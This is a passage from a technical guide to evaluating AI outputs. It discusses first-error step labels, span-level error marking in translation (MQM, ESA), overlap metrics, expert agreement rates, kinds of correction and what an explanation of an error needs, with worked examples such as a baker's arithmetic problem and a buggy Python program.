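Most datasets with step labels follow the first-error convention. Lightman and colleagues adopted it for most of PRM800K to keep the comparison with whole-solution verdicts fair. *AutoPRM* (2024) instead labels every step after the first significant error as incorrect. This is reasonable for training a reward model to recognise whether a solution is still on course, but less suitable for a person's evaluation, because the extra labels follow automatically from the first one.

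*AutoPRM* also repeats Uesato and colleagues' useful definition of a significant error as a step whose reasoning is incorrect, or one that makes the correct solution unreachable unless someone revises it. In the baker's problem, the error is in step 2, because rewriting step 3 correctly while keeping the 110 rolls would not help, but rewriting step 2 would.

The convention hides any independent errors further on. Suppose step 4 had said that 11 × $3 = $36. The two errors would then cancel, and the model would reach the right answer of $30. An evaluator who reported only step 2 would have followed the convention, but a developer counting the model's multiplication errors would miss the one in step 4. Anyone who plans to repair an output, and not just score the evaluator, should therefore ask for every independent error and leave out only the inherited ones.

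Solutions to hard problems often reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Zheng and colleagues found an error in 3.5 percent of solutions with correct final answers to grade-school problems, and in 51.8 percent of those to problems from Omni-MATH, another olympiad-level collection. The solutions came from open models released before 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

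In *ProcessBench*, a solution gets the number of its earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. A model's answer counts only if it gives exactly that number. The overall score combines two accuracies:

F1 = 2 × a × b / (a + b)

Here *a* is the share of flawed solutions for which the model names the right step, and *b* is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. A model that accepts every solution, or rejects every one, scores zero because either *a* or *b* is zero. Applied to the GPQA Diamond Plus results in the previous section, the formula gives GPT-4o 0.51 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.44. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named more of the errors but scored lower because it rejected more correct solutions. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses this measure. In that paper, a model estimates after each step how likely it is that the reasoning so far is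 valid, and the first step with an estimate below 0.5 counts as its answer.

First errors also tend to come early, which helps guessers. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out that if every step has the same chance *p* of being wrong, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution:

chance that the first error is in step t = (1 − p)^(t − 1) × p

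If *p*, the chance that a step is wrong when all earlier steps are right, is 10 percent, the first error falls in step 1 in 10 percent of solutions, in step 5 in 6.6 percent and in step 10 in 3.9 percent. Among ten-step solutions that contain an error, always naming step 1 would be right 15 percent of the time. Zheng and colleagues found a large share of the errors in the early steps. A test of evaluators should therefore report how often always naming the same step would be right.

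### Marking stretches of text

Translation researchers have long experience with freely marked errors. A translation has no steps or final answer, and it can contain several unrelated errors. Many projects use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a catalogue of error types with rules for applying it. In Freitag and colleagues' version, translators reviewing the text highlighted each error, gave it a category such as accuracy or style, and rated its severity, which later determined its penalty. They marked at most the five worst errors in each segment so that long segments would not dominate the results. The marks on a very bad segment are therefore not a complete list of its errors.

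Freitag and colleagues argue that any score for a translation already depends on the errors the evaluator noticed, so the evaluator might as well write them down. When evaluators did this using MQM, the ranking of ten English–German translations changed considerably. One translation by a human rose from last in the original evaluation to third, behind two others by humans. But another group of professional translators, who only gave scores from 0 to 6, also put it third, so most of that change probably came from employing professionals. The marked errors are still valuable because a developer can use them to see which words were wrong.

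Marking, categorising and rating every error is slow. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler method, ESA. The evaluator marks each error as minor or major, without a category, and then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100 with the marks in view. In the paper's trial, the median time per paragraph was 29 seconds, compared with 38 for MQM, and the evaluators needed no training in the MQM categories.

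The number of marks can differ from the number of mistakes. In one of their examples, "I've entered the burrata dimension" became "ich habe die Burrata-Dimension eingegeben". *Eingegeben* means "entered" in the sense of typing something in. The right verb, *eingetreten*, takes the auxiliary *bin* instead of *habe*. The evaluator marked both *habe* and *eingegeben*, although the translator's only mistake was to misunderstand "entered". This resembles the baker's slip, except that the second mark is useful here because someone fixing the sentence has to change both words.

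Evaluators also notice errors that they don't mark. To check whether people were paying attention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words. ESA evaluators gave the damaged version a lower score 86 percent of the time but marked the random words only 56 percent of the time. For MQM the figures were 78 and 76 percent. ESA evaluators also give a final score, which may make marking errors seem less necessary. A project that needs to know where the errors are should tell evaluators to mark them even when the score already reflects them.

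ESA has since become common in large evaluations. Professional translators used it on nearly 50,000 outputs from the 2024 shared task of WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compared models' marks with the translators' on 2,854 of these outputs, in nine languages. Marks in this dataset can begin or end inside a word, but they can't overlap. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), evaluators see several translations of the same document at once and mark the errors in each. The scores go up in steps of 5, with written descriptions of different levels.

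In another variant, a model marks errors first and the evaluator then revises the marks. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), this raised the number of marks from 0.5 to 1.6 per segment and cut the time per mark from 71 to 31 seconds. When the model had marked nothing, people usually added nothing, which the paper takes as confirmation that the model misses few errors. It could also mean that evaluators look less carefully at segments the model left unmarked. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to give the same segments to people who can't see the model's marks.

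### How much overlap makes a hit

Two people who see the same error rarely mark exactly the same letters. Suppose that a model summarises a medicine leaflet and writes, "The patient should take two tablets four times a day with food." The leaflet says two times a day, and the reference annotation marks the words "four times a day". Researchers can measure how well an evaluator's mark fits the reference with three numbers:

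precision = words in both marks / words in the evaluator's mark

recall = words in both marks / words in the reference mark

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| The evaluator marks | Words marked | Words shared | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "four" | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| "two tablets four times a day" | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| The whole sentence | 12 | 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

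The evaluator who marked "four" gets the lowest score despite finding the one word that has to change. Marking the whole sentence scores higher, although it leaves the reader to work out whether the problem is the dose, the frequency or the food. Overlap scores therefore measure both whether people found the error and whether they drew its boundaries in the same way. Guidelines can reduce this problem by telling evaluators and whoever writes the reference to mark the shortest stretch of text that has to change. The reference here would then be "four", and the evaluator who marked it would score 1.

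A more lenient rule accepts any overlap. Kocmi and colleagues counted two marks as matching if they shared at least one character. Under this rule, all three evaluators in the table would have a match, but so would anyone who marked every sentence in the summary. The rule therefore needs either a second measure that counts marks with no match or a limit on how long a mark can be.

It also makes the result depend heavily on who marks more. The experts who did the original MQM annotation for WMT made 3.37 marks per segment, while the ESA evaluators in this comparison made 0.45. The experts' marks covered 93 percent of the ESA marks, but the ESA marks covered only 29 percent of the experts'. With the experts as the reference, the 93 percent corresponds to the ESA evaluators' precision and the 29 percent to their recall, both counted in whole marks. The calculation treats a segment without marks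 as completely covered, so the 93 percent in particular is probably too high.

In *RUBRIC-MQM*, Kim (2025) avoided the matching problem by tagging each error and asking a model only for the error's category and severity. This makes the answers easy to score, but it can't show whether the model would have found the error itself. Even with the errors tagged, GPT-4o chose the right category out of ten in only 28.2 percent of cases, so evaluators who agree on where an error is may still disagree on its category.

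Radiologists face a similar problem. A scan can contain several lesions or none, and a reader who calls a scan "abnormal" may have been looking at healthy tissue. In free-response scoring, the reader marks every suspicious spot, and a mark counts as finding a lesion if it falls within a distance the researchers set in advance. Any other mark is a false alarm, meaning a reported error (here, a lesion) that isn't there. If the limit is 10 millimetres and a scan has two lesions, a reader who places one mark 4 millimetres from the first lesion and another 30 millimetres from the second has found one lesion, missed one and raised one false alarm. Researchers report both the share of lesions found and the average number of false alarms per image, so nobody can do well by covering the scan with marks.

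Researchers evaluating AI outputs can also count false alarms separately, but a permitted distance works less well for text. A mark a few millimetres off in an image almost certainly refers to the same lesion, whereas two neighbouring sentences can contain unrelated errors. If researchers accepted the step before or after the right one, a random guess in a ten-step solution would succeed 28 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. In the baker's problem, they would also give credit to someone who named step 3, even though that person may have noticed that there should be 12 bags without finding out why there were 11. It is safer to require the exact step and record near misses separately.

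### Errors without a clear place

An omission leaves no words in the output to mark. Kocmi and colleagues had evaluators mark only the translation and not the source, so that the method could later work for audio and video. They therefore added a special tag for missing content. But a tag alone doesn't show what is missing. Suppose the leaflet summary leaves out both the maximum dose and a warning about alcohol, and the reference lists only the warning. An evaluator who used the tag because of the dose would match the reference by accident. Evaluators should write down what is missing, and whoever compares their answers with the reference should use that description to decide whether they match.

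In mathematics, an omission can often be located at the step that depends on what is missing. Zheng and colleagues count a step as wrong if it lacks a condition or justification that the solution needs. For example, if a solution divides both sides of an equation by *x* without considering that *x* could be zero, the error is in the division.

When two passages contradict each other, the evaluator should first check whether one of them is right. Suppose the summary says early on to take the tablets with food and later to take them on an empty stomach. If the leaflet says "with food", only the later sentence is wrong, and marking both would add a false alarm. If nothing shows which is right, the evaluator should name both passages and report them as one error. Labels on single sentences can't record this, so the reference needs a note that links the two. In step-by-step solutions, a contradiction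 becomes visible only at the later step, but the mistake may be in the earlier one, so an evaluator who notices a conflict at step 6 has to go back and check the step it conflicts with.

A model can choose a wrong method and carry it out correctly. Suppose a car drives to a town at 60 kilometres per hour and returns at 40, and a model has to find its average speed for the whole trip. The model writes that the average speed is the mean of the two speeds, then calculates (60 + 40) / 2 = 50. The correct answer is 48, because the car spends more time at the lower speed. The arithmetic is correct, so an evaluator who marks "50" has marked a consequence of the error. The error itself is in the sentence that chooses the method. If the model starts with the formula without stating its method, the error is in the formula.

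Misleading but true statements cause the most disagreement. "No study has found that this drug harms the liver" is true if no study has ever looked, but most readers would conclude that the drug is safe. The reviewers of the CELS arguments were told to report sentences that seemed true but misleading, so such a sentence could be labelled "flawed". Lightman and colleagues let their labellers mark a step as neutral instead of positive or negative. They say a neutral step could be subtly misleading, or a poor suggestion that was still valid. This let them decide later how to treat such steps, and their reward model did best when they counted neutral steps as correct. In their summary of the labelling instructions, however, a neutral step is correct and reasonable but makes no progress. A labeller who followed that definition might well have rejected a misleading step, so the neutral label doesn't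 reliably show which steps were misleading.

Misleading statements also make it harder to identify the first error. Recchia and colleagues told the experts revising flawed solutions for GPQA Diamond Plus that each solution should have a clear first error that other experts would agree on. In the 2025 version of the paper, a model that was shown both solutions, labeled as correct and flawed, identified the same first error as the reference for 92.6 percent of the Modified TheoremQA problems, but for only 73.8 percent of those in GPQA Diamond Plus. GPQA Diamond Plus has more deceptive solutions, and the researchers suspect that people can reasonably disagree about which claims in them are errors and which are merely misleading. Evaluators could avoid some of this disagreement by labeling misleading statements separately. If the first misleading step comes before the first false one, they can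 report both.

### How far experts agree on the place

The reviewers in CELS worked independently, except on five surgery questions where one reviewer could see the other's conclusions. For surgery and Lojban, two people reviewed each sentence. A sentence is "flawed" if both reported a problem, "ambiguous" if only one did, and "correct" if neither did. The law arguments had three reviewers, and a sentence in them is "flawed" if at least two reported a problem, "ambiguous" if only one did, and "correct" if none did.

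| Subject | Sentences | Correct | Ambiguous | Flawed | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lojban | 1,938 | 528 | 308 | 1,102 | 84.1% | 0.658 |
| Surgery | 2,383 | 1,306 | 479 | 598 | 79.9% | 0.577 |
| Law | 522 | 223 | 103 | 196 | 80.3% | 0.507 to 0.534 for each pair |

The lawyers agreed least as measured by kappa, which was calculated between two people at a time in every subject. Their 80.3 percent looks slightly better than the result for surgery, but it counts a sentence as agreement even when two lawyers rejected it and one accepted it.

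"Ambiguous" describes the reviewers' answers and not necessarily the sentence, since one of them may have overlooked a plain error or objected to something that was fine. Recchia and colleagues leave ambiguous sentences out when they test models, which makes the test easier. To check the effect, they asked three more clinicians to label 204 of the surgery sentences. On the 168 where the original reviewers had agreed, the majority of the new clinicians gave the same label 91.1 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.764. Figures from such a filtered set overstate how well an evaluator would do on a complete text, which still includes the ambiguous sentences.

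*ProcessBench* went through a similar selection. Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the earliest error in each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined, and Zheng and colleagues discarded the solution unless three of the five gave the same answer. They lost about 30 percent of the solutions during annotation, mostly for this reason, even though the experts had a correct solution to refer to. Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed immediately in these shares of cases:

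| Source of the problems | Flawed solutions | Correct solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Experts agree less as the problems get harder, and they always agree much less on flawed solutions than on correct ones. One reason is that experts who find no error all give the same answer, while those who find an error agree only if they choose the same step.

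Agreement on freely marked text is lower still, even when the same person marks it twice. Kocmi and colleagues asked evaluators to annotate the same translations again after two months. With MQM, the two rounds agreed on whether a segment contained any error 61.9 percent of the time, but a mark overlapped with an earlier one only 29.3 percent of the time. (The paper attributes the 29.3 percent to MQM in one place and to ESA in another, but it probably belongs to MQM, because it appears beside error categories, which only MQM has.) When they compared their MQM evaluators with the original WMT experts, the overlap was higher, at 50.2 percent. This isn't evidence of closer agreement, because the WMT experts had marked more than six times as many errors, which made a mark much more likely to overlap with one of theirs.

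Agreement on scores can hide disagreement about where the errors are, because two raters can reach the same score by marking different words. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites agreement between pairs of MQM raters of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, from Freitag and colleagues' study. Those figures compare the raters' scores after sorting them into bins.

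Such differences matter most when one person's marks serve as the reference. Kocmi and colleagues' own MQM evaluators were professionals with experience of the method, yet they made only 0.53 marks per segment, compared with 3.37 by the WMT experts. If the shorter list were the reference, a careful evaluator would appear to raise many false alarms, even if most of the extra errors were real. Somebody should reread the passage before researchers count an unmatched mark as a false alarm.

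## Giving the correct alternative

An evaluator can mark the right step without knowing what should be there. They could pick step 2 of the baker's problem by guessing, but someone who writes "150 − 30 = 120" has almost certainly done the subtraction. Other people can also check a correction. If they put 120 into step 2 and redo the later steps, the baker fills 12 bags, takes in $36 and has $30 left.

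A correction proves less when there are few alternatives. The CELS arguments answer questions with two options, so anyone who rejects one option automatically "corrects" it to the other. The questions in Adversarial MedQA have five options, so an evaluator who knows only that the model's answer is wrong will guess the right one by chance 25 percent of the time. Similarly, if a model writes that a drug raises blood pressure, "lowers" is an easy guess for someone who has never heard of the drug.

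### Four kinds of correction

| Kind | Example | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right final answer | "She has $30 left." | Where the model went wrong |
| Repair of the faulty step | "Step 2 should be 150 − 30 = 120." | Whether the later steps contain errors of their own |
| Full rewrite | A new solution that ends in $30 | Which of the changes were necessary |
| Counterexample | "For 900, 900 and 800, the hills program prints only two lines." | Where the fault is and how to fix it |

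The right final answer may be all that a user of the output needs. But giving it doesn't help when the model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, as with the two days in a day, because the answer needs no correction.

Evaluators can correct the faulty step and also give a new final answer. In *RealCritic*, a test of how well models criticise solutions, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) told the models to copy every step before the first error, correct that step and continue to the answer. A reader can then compare the two versions to find the first step the model changed.

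A counterexample is an input on which the output fails. To give one, an evaluator has to know what the right result would be. The heights 900, 900 and 800 count against the hills program only because the exercise requires three lines. Counterexamples can also disprove general claims. If a model claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, an evaluator can refute it with n = 40, because the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. But a true theorem has no counterexamples, so if the proof is bad, the evaluator has to show which step fails.

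Finding a counterexample can be hard. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) describes a test in which models had to find inputs that make incorrect programs fail. The models included o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, which could solve up to half of the underlying problems. The paper concludes that refuting a subtly wrong solution is sometimes harder for models than solving the problem. One likely reason is that a subtle bug may affect very few inputs.

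### Test cases in Python650

When Recchia and colleagues built Python650, two programmers independently judged each program and had to support their verdicts with test cases. Anyone who judged the program wrong had to supply one test case that it fails, and anyone who judged it right had to supply four that it passes. The programmers saw GPT-4's arguments for and against the program only afterwards, so the arguments couldn't influence these verdicts.

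This procedure produced the 96.6 percent agreement (kappa 0.932) reported earlier, which means the annotators disagreed about 22 of the 648 programs. In roughly ten other cases, they agreed with each other but contradicted the researchers' own label. A university lecturer with a doctorate in computer science decided all of these cases. The researchers removed two problems from the original 650 because the programs' output depended on which Python interpreter ran them.

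Shared mistakes can't explain much of the agreement between the two annotators. The researchers had confirmed the bugs by running the original test cases, and both annotators gave the expected verdict on about 95 percent of the programs.

Requiring test cases probably helped. An annotator who misreads the code and expects it to fail will have trouble finding a failing input, and one who thinks the program is right may come across a failing input while looking for four that pass. The requirement could also increase agreement without improving the verdicts. If two annotators suspect a bug but can't find a failing input, both may give up and call the program correct.

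The data can't show how much the requirement to supply test cases contributed to agreement, because every annotator had to follow it. The lower agreement on the surgery sentences isn't a fair comparison, since the subject, the reviewers and what they judged were all different. Competition problems specify exactly what a program should print, so programmers might have agreed almost as often without supplying test cases. To find out, researchers could give the same programs to two randomly assigned groups, require test cases from only one, and compare the groups' agreement, accuracy and speed.

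Although one failing test is enough to prove a program wrong, a program can pass four tests and still have a bug. Suppose someone tests the hills program with random whole-number heights from 0 to 10,000. Only about one input in a thousand has a tie that affects the three greatest heights, so four random tests would miss the bug 99.6 percent of the time. Evaluators should therefore choose inputs likely to expose bugs, such as equal values, zeros and the largest number allowed, and explain why they chose them.

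A failing test also doesn't describe the bug. Recchia and colleagues had no expert descriptions of the errors in the Python650 programs, so when they gave models the programs without arguments, they could score only the verdicts. If they had asked annotators to add a sentence on what causes the failure, they could have tested whether models find the bug.

### When several corrections are right

Research on correcting learners' English shows how widely valid corrections can differ. Bryant and Ng (2015), in *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, had ten native speakers correct 50 student essays. In one sentence, a student began with "To put it in the nutshell" and argued that people "have the obligation" to inform relatives of genetic test results. No two of the ten produced the same corrected sentence. Most changed "the nutshell" to "a nutshell",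 but one wrote "In summary" and another left the idiom unchanged. Some replaced "have the obligation" with "be obligated".

A low score against a single reference is poor evidence that someone corrects badly. Bryant and Ng scored each person's corrections against those of the others, using a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. The same corrections averaged 45.9 out of 100 when compared with one other person's, and 72.6 when compared with nine other people's, with the best match chosen for each sentence.

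Kappa has the same weakness because it counts two different valid corrections as disagreement. Bryant and Ng cite an earlier study in which two people filled in missing prepositions and reached a kappa of only 0.7, although many of their differing choices were acceptable. Agreement was higher for errors with few possible corrections, such as a missing plural "s", than for poor word choice.

Collecting more references helps less than one might expect. Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, collected corrections of 52 sentences of at most 15 words and used them to estimate how many more existed, which averaged 1,351 per sentence. Most were rare, but people judged even the rarest to be valid 78 percent of the time. Even with 20 references per sentence, someone who always corrected perfectly would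 exactly match one of them only about half the time.

An evaluator who is scored this way can do better by leaving errors alone. Choshen and Abend show that, under a simple scoring rule, correcting a phrase is a bad bet when

c × r < 1 − d

Here *d* is the chance that the phrase is wrong, *c* is the chance of producing a valid correction, and *r* is the chance that the references contain a valid correction. Suppose an evaluator is 80 percent sure that a phrase is wrong and has a 70 percent chance of correcting it properly, but the references cover only a quarter of the valid corrections. Correcting the phrase earns credit 17.5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for leaving it alone. Grammar systems of the time often made about a tenth as many corrections as people did, which is what this incentive would produce.

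It is better to treat the reference correction as an example and check whether the evaluator's version meets the task's requirements. For the hills program, an evaluator could delete the comparison or write three separate `print` lines. Both versions pass the tests, so both should get credit.

Evaluators can make this checking easier by giving the smallest sufficient edit, which is the least change that makes the passage correct. In an example from Tang and colleagues, two people each take 48 minutes to mow a lawn, a third takes 24, and the question is how many lawns they can mow together in two hours. A model correctly calculated 2.5, 2.5 and 5 lawns, but then rounded each 2.5 down to 2 and answered 9. When it reviewed its solution, it identified the rounding, but replaced the whole calculation with one based on a combined rate of one twelfth of a lawn per minute, which gives the right answer,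 10. A smaller edit would have removed the rounding and added 2.5, 2.5 and 5, making it obvious that the rounding was the error.

An edit is sufficient only if it repairs the reasoning. In the baker's problem, the smallest edit that produces the right answer is to change $27 to $30 in the last line, but this leaves a false subtraction in step 2 and makes step 5 false too. After repairing the reasoning, the evaluator should update the steps that inherited the error.

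The rule doesn't settle what needs correcting. Bryant and Ng told their annotators to highlight a "minimal error string", but one made 5,560 edits to the essays and another only 2,391. Small edits can also leave text awkward. *JFLEG* (2017), a collection of corrected sentences, was designed to move the field beyond minimal corrections towards fluent English. Choshen and Abend object that rewriting for fluency increases the number of valid corrections and makes scoring even harder. For evaluations of AI outputs, the smallest edit is usually the better default because the correction is meant to show what was wrong. Someone who wants a polished text can ask for a rewrite separately.

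### Corrections that don't show understanding

An evaluator with an answer key can copy the right answer without understanding the error. In the problem about the car's average speed, writing "48", the answer in the key, doesn't show that the evaluator knows why averaging the two speeds is wrong. Recchia and colleagues avoided this in Adversarial MedQA by not giving the clinicians the key. If evaluators need a key, they should have to fix the model's own solution. A list of final answers is little help with that, and even a full worked solution may use a different method.

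Sometimes a correction fixes one error and adds another. Suppose an evaluator of the medicine leaflet summary changes "four times a day with food" to "twice a day before meals". The frequency is now right, but the leaflet says to take the tablets with food. Whoever checks the correction should read the whole revised passage or, for a program, run all the tests and not just the one that failed before.

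Evaluators also correct harmless passages. Someone might delete the comparison in the hills program and also replace `range(3)` with `(0, 1, 2)`, which does the same thing. The new program passes every test, so both edits can seem necessary. Undoing them one at a time shows that only the deletion was needed, because the program still works with `range(3)` restored but fails again with the comparison restored. For prose, one can ask the evaluator what would go wrong if the original words stayed.

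### Questions with no correct alternative

Some questions don't have a right answer. The Lojban questions in CELS asked which of two sentences was grammatical. For 18 of them, the second reviewer argued that neither was, because both broke certain rules of sentence construction. The first reviewer replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking such rules makes a sentence ungrammatical, and that the official answers were still clearly better than the alternatives. In two of the medical questions, the official answer was the better of the two options, but an unlisted treatment or test would have been better still. Recchia and colleagues kept all 20 questions and marked them "inferior" so that other researchers can decide whether to use them.

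An evaluator who has to choose an option for such a question will appear to endorse that option. The form should therefore allow "none of these", with a reason. It should also allow "better than the alternative, but not correct", which would have recorded both the first reviewer's point and the second reviewer's objection.

A question can also rest on a false assumption. If a user asks what year Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity and the model answers 1921, the evaluator should correct the assumption, since the prize was mainly for his work on the photoelectric effect and no other year would be right. Similarly, if the summary gives a dose for children but the leaflet doesn't, the evaluator should delete the dose rather than look for a better one.

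### Grading a critique by the revision it leads to

Several researchers have tried to grade a critique, meaning a written account of an output's flaws, by whether it leads to a correct revision. Tang and colleagues wanted an alternative to grading critiques by their verdicts. They had graduate students review critiques of solutions to 100 mathematics problems. Of these critiques, 26.0 percent had the right verdict but were low quality, for example because they missed the real error. They made up about a third of all critiques with the right verdict.

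They also counted 14.6 percent of the critiques as high-quality despite a wrong verdict. This figure is less convincing, because for these critiques the students were asked only whether the analysis contradicted the verdict. A critique that consistently defended a flawed solution would have counted as high-quality.

In *RealCritic*, a model receives a question and a solution, writes a critique and then gives a corrected solution. Its score is the share of corrected solutions with the right final answer. Half of the original solutions are right, so a model that returned everything unchanged would score 50 percent. On the graduate-level science questions, all six models scored below that, which means they made more solutions wrong than they fixed.

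The models date from 2024, but their scores reveal a weakness in the method:

| Model | Average when answering the questions itself | Average when correcting given solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 58.7% |

Four of the six models would have scored higher if they had ignored the solution and submitted their own answer. The method can therefore reward a model for solving problems instead of criticising solutions. Tang and colleagues anticipated this and told the models to criticise first. In a manual review of 100 critiques, 98 percent followed the required procedure. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model could follow the procedure and still get the right answer by solving the problem itself.

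Having a different model write the revision separates critiquing from revising. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), a separate model writes one revised response for each critique, and human judges compare both the critiques and the revisions. But a strong reviser can repair the output despite a poor critique. Suppose a reviser fixes 70 of 100 flawed solutions when told only that they are wrong, 74 with one evaluator's critiques and 78 with another's. The second evaluator's critiques added eight repairs, twice as many as the first's, though the totals look similar. Researchers should report these gains over the baseline of 70, and a weaker reviser would make them easier to see. They should also watch for critiques that just state the final answer, since the reviser can copy it.

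Conversely, a revision can fail even when the critique is good. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models, including Claude 3.7, often fail to incorporate the feedback they receive. The paper rules out several explanations, such as the model's confidence in its first answer, but doesn't find the cause.

Some training methods are designed to make the reward more informative. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards a critic both for judging the solution correctly and for leading to a better revision. The resulting critic could identify the faulty step in *ProcessBench* solutions even though its training included no step labels, so rewarding revisions may also teach a model to locate errors. *ReCrit* (2026) bases the reward on how the answer changes after the critique. The largest reward is for correcting a wrong answer, and the largest penalty is for making a right answer wrong. Keeping a right answer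 gets a smaller reward. Leaving a wrong answer uncorrected gets only a slight penalty, because a heavy penalty could teach the model to change answers blindly.

Someone can often test a human evaluator's correction by applying it exactly as written. For example, they can delete the two lines from the hills program and run the tests, or put 120 into the baker's second step and redo the arithmetic. This avoids using a reviser, who might improve the correction without saying so.

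## Explaining why it is an error

Someone can repair the hills program by deleting lines until the tests pass, and never find out what was wrong with it. The correction would be right, but without an explanation of the error, this person couldn't tell whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere in the code, or convince a colleague who thinks the original was fine.

### What an explanation needs

A sufficient explanation includes the wrong claim or instruction, the fact or rule it breaks, and how that affects the answer. For the hills program, the explanation is that the comparison skips a repeated height, but the program must print three heights even if some are equal, so the third line is missing.

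If one part is missing, the reader has to work it out:

| Missing part | What the evaluator writes | What the reader still doesn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | "The exercise wants three heights even if some are equal, but for 900, 900 and 800 the program prints two." | Which line causes this |
| Rule | "The comparison skips a height equal to the one before, so for 900, 900 and 800 the program prints two lines." | Whether this is wrong, since the exercise might have asked for different heights |
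| Consequence | "The comparison skips a height equal to the one before, but the exercise counts every mountain." | Whether the program prints too few lines or fills the gap with a lower mountain |

Evaluators who have just read the task easily forget to state the rule because it seems obvious. GPT-4 also left it out of an argument for the program, collected by Recchia and colleagues, that described the skipping accurately but didn't compare it with what the exercise requires.

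The same parts explain errors outside programming. In the medicine leaflet summary, the claim is "four times a day", the fact is that the leaflet says two, and the consequence is that the patient takes double the daily dose. In the problem about the car, the claim is that the average speed is the mean of the two speeds, the rule is that average speed is total distance divided by total time, and the consequence is an answer of 50 instead of 48.

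Sometimes an error has no effect on the final answer. In four of the 95 flawed solutions in Modified TheoremQA, the answer is right by coincidence despite a significant calculation error. In such cases, the evaluator should say that the answer is unaffected and show where the step would fail. For example, "there are two days in a day" doesn't change the answer when the question is about two days, but someone who used it to work out the masks needed for a week would still get 12.

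An explanation also has to add something to the verdict. In *The nature of feedback*, Nelson and Schunn (2009) studied students' comments on each other's essays and recorded an explanation as absent if it was empty or circular. "The comparison is a mistake because it is incorrect" would not count. The comment had to say why the problem existed or what specifically was bad about the passage. In practice, an explanation can stop when it reaches something the reader can check without trusting the evaluator, such as the wording of the exercise, a line in the leaflet or a short calculation.

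### Hard cases

These six evaluations of the hills program, made up for illustration, all have the right verdict:

| Evaluation | Location | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Wrong. The loop is wrong." | Right but broad | None |
| "Wrong. It sorts the heights in the wrong order." | Wrong | False alarm |
| "Wrong. The names are unclear." | Doesn't locate the error | Nitpick |
| "Wrong. For 900, 900 and 800 it prints only two lines." | None | Consequence only |
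| "Wrong. The sorting line removes repeated heights, so for 900, 900 and 800 it prints two lines, and the exercise requires three." | Wrong | Right rule and consequence, wrong claim |
| "Wrong. The answer key says so." | None | None |

"The loop is wrong" deserves some credit for location, because the faulty comparison is inside the loop. But someone who mistakenly thinks that `range(3)` starts at 1, and that the loop therefore misses the highest mountain, would write the same sentence. It deserves no credit as an explanation, because a reader can't tell which of the two problems the evaluator had in mind.

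The complaint about sorting is more specific and refers to a real rule, but it is wrong. The exercise asks for descending order, and the program's `reverse=True` puts the greatest height first. A detailed explanation of an error that doesn't exist should get no more credit than a vague one, and it may take more of the reader's time.

The complaint about unclear names is partly true. In the version of the program shown earlier, the list called `hills` contains heights, so `heights` would be a better name. But renaming it would not change the output, so the complaint is a nitpick, a real fault too small to matter for the task. The name could have mattered if the task had been to write example code for beginners, so evaluators need to know what the output is for to judge how much a fault matters.

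A failing input shows the consequence of an error but not its cause, since the program might skip repeated heights or always print two lines. The evaluator can narrow down the cause by adding a similar input that works. If 900, 850 and 800 produces three lines and 900, 900 and 800 produces two, the repeated height almost certainly triggers the error. Together the two inputs nearly explain the error, but they don't show which line of code is wrong.

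When an evaluator gives the right reason but cites the wrong line, it helps to ask what would happen if a programmer acted on the evaluation. Sorting doesn't remove repeated heights, so someone who rewrote the sorting line would leave the bug in place. The evaluator understands the symptom and the rule, and should get credit for those, but not for the claim or the location. A slip in numbering deserves more leniency. The comparison is on line 4 of the listing if the comment at the top is counted, and on line 3 otherwise. An evaluator who gives the wrong number but quotes the comparison has found the right line. Recchia and colleagues told the annotators who reviewed GPT-4's arguments about programs to quote the problematic passages, which is a good general rule.

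An answer key can support a verdict without explaining it, and the key may itself be wrong. For 97 of the 319 questions in Adversarial MedQA, neither of the two clinicians chose the answer in the key. The researchers couldn't tell whether the clinicians had made mistakes, the key was wrong, or British and American medical practice differed. Citing an expert who only confirms that the output is wrong doesn't explain the error either. A citation does explain the error when the source contains the rule that the output broke. For example, "The leaflet says two times a day" explains an error in a summary of that leaflet, because the summary is supposed to agree with it.

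### A rubric for explanations

Rubrik, a rubric by Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to grade explanations by their content. It sorts explanations into three types. A commentary states an action, such as choosing an answer, and gives a reason. A justification adds evidence. An argument also includes emotional appeals and qualifiers, which usually show that the writer wants to persuade. For example, "The comparison is wrong because it skips heights" would be a commentary, and adding the failing input would make it a justification.

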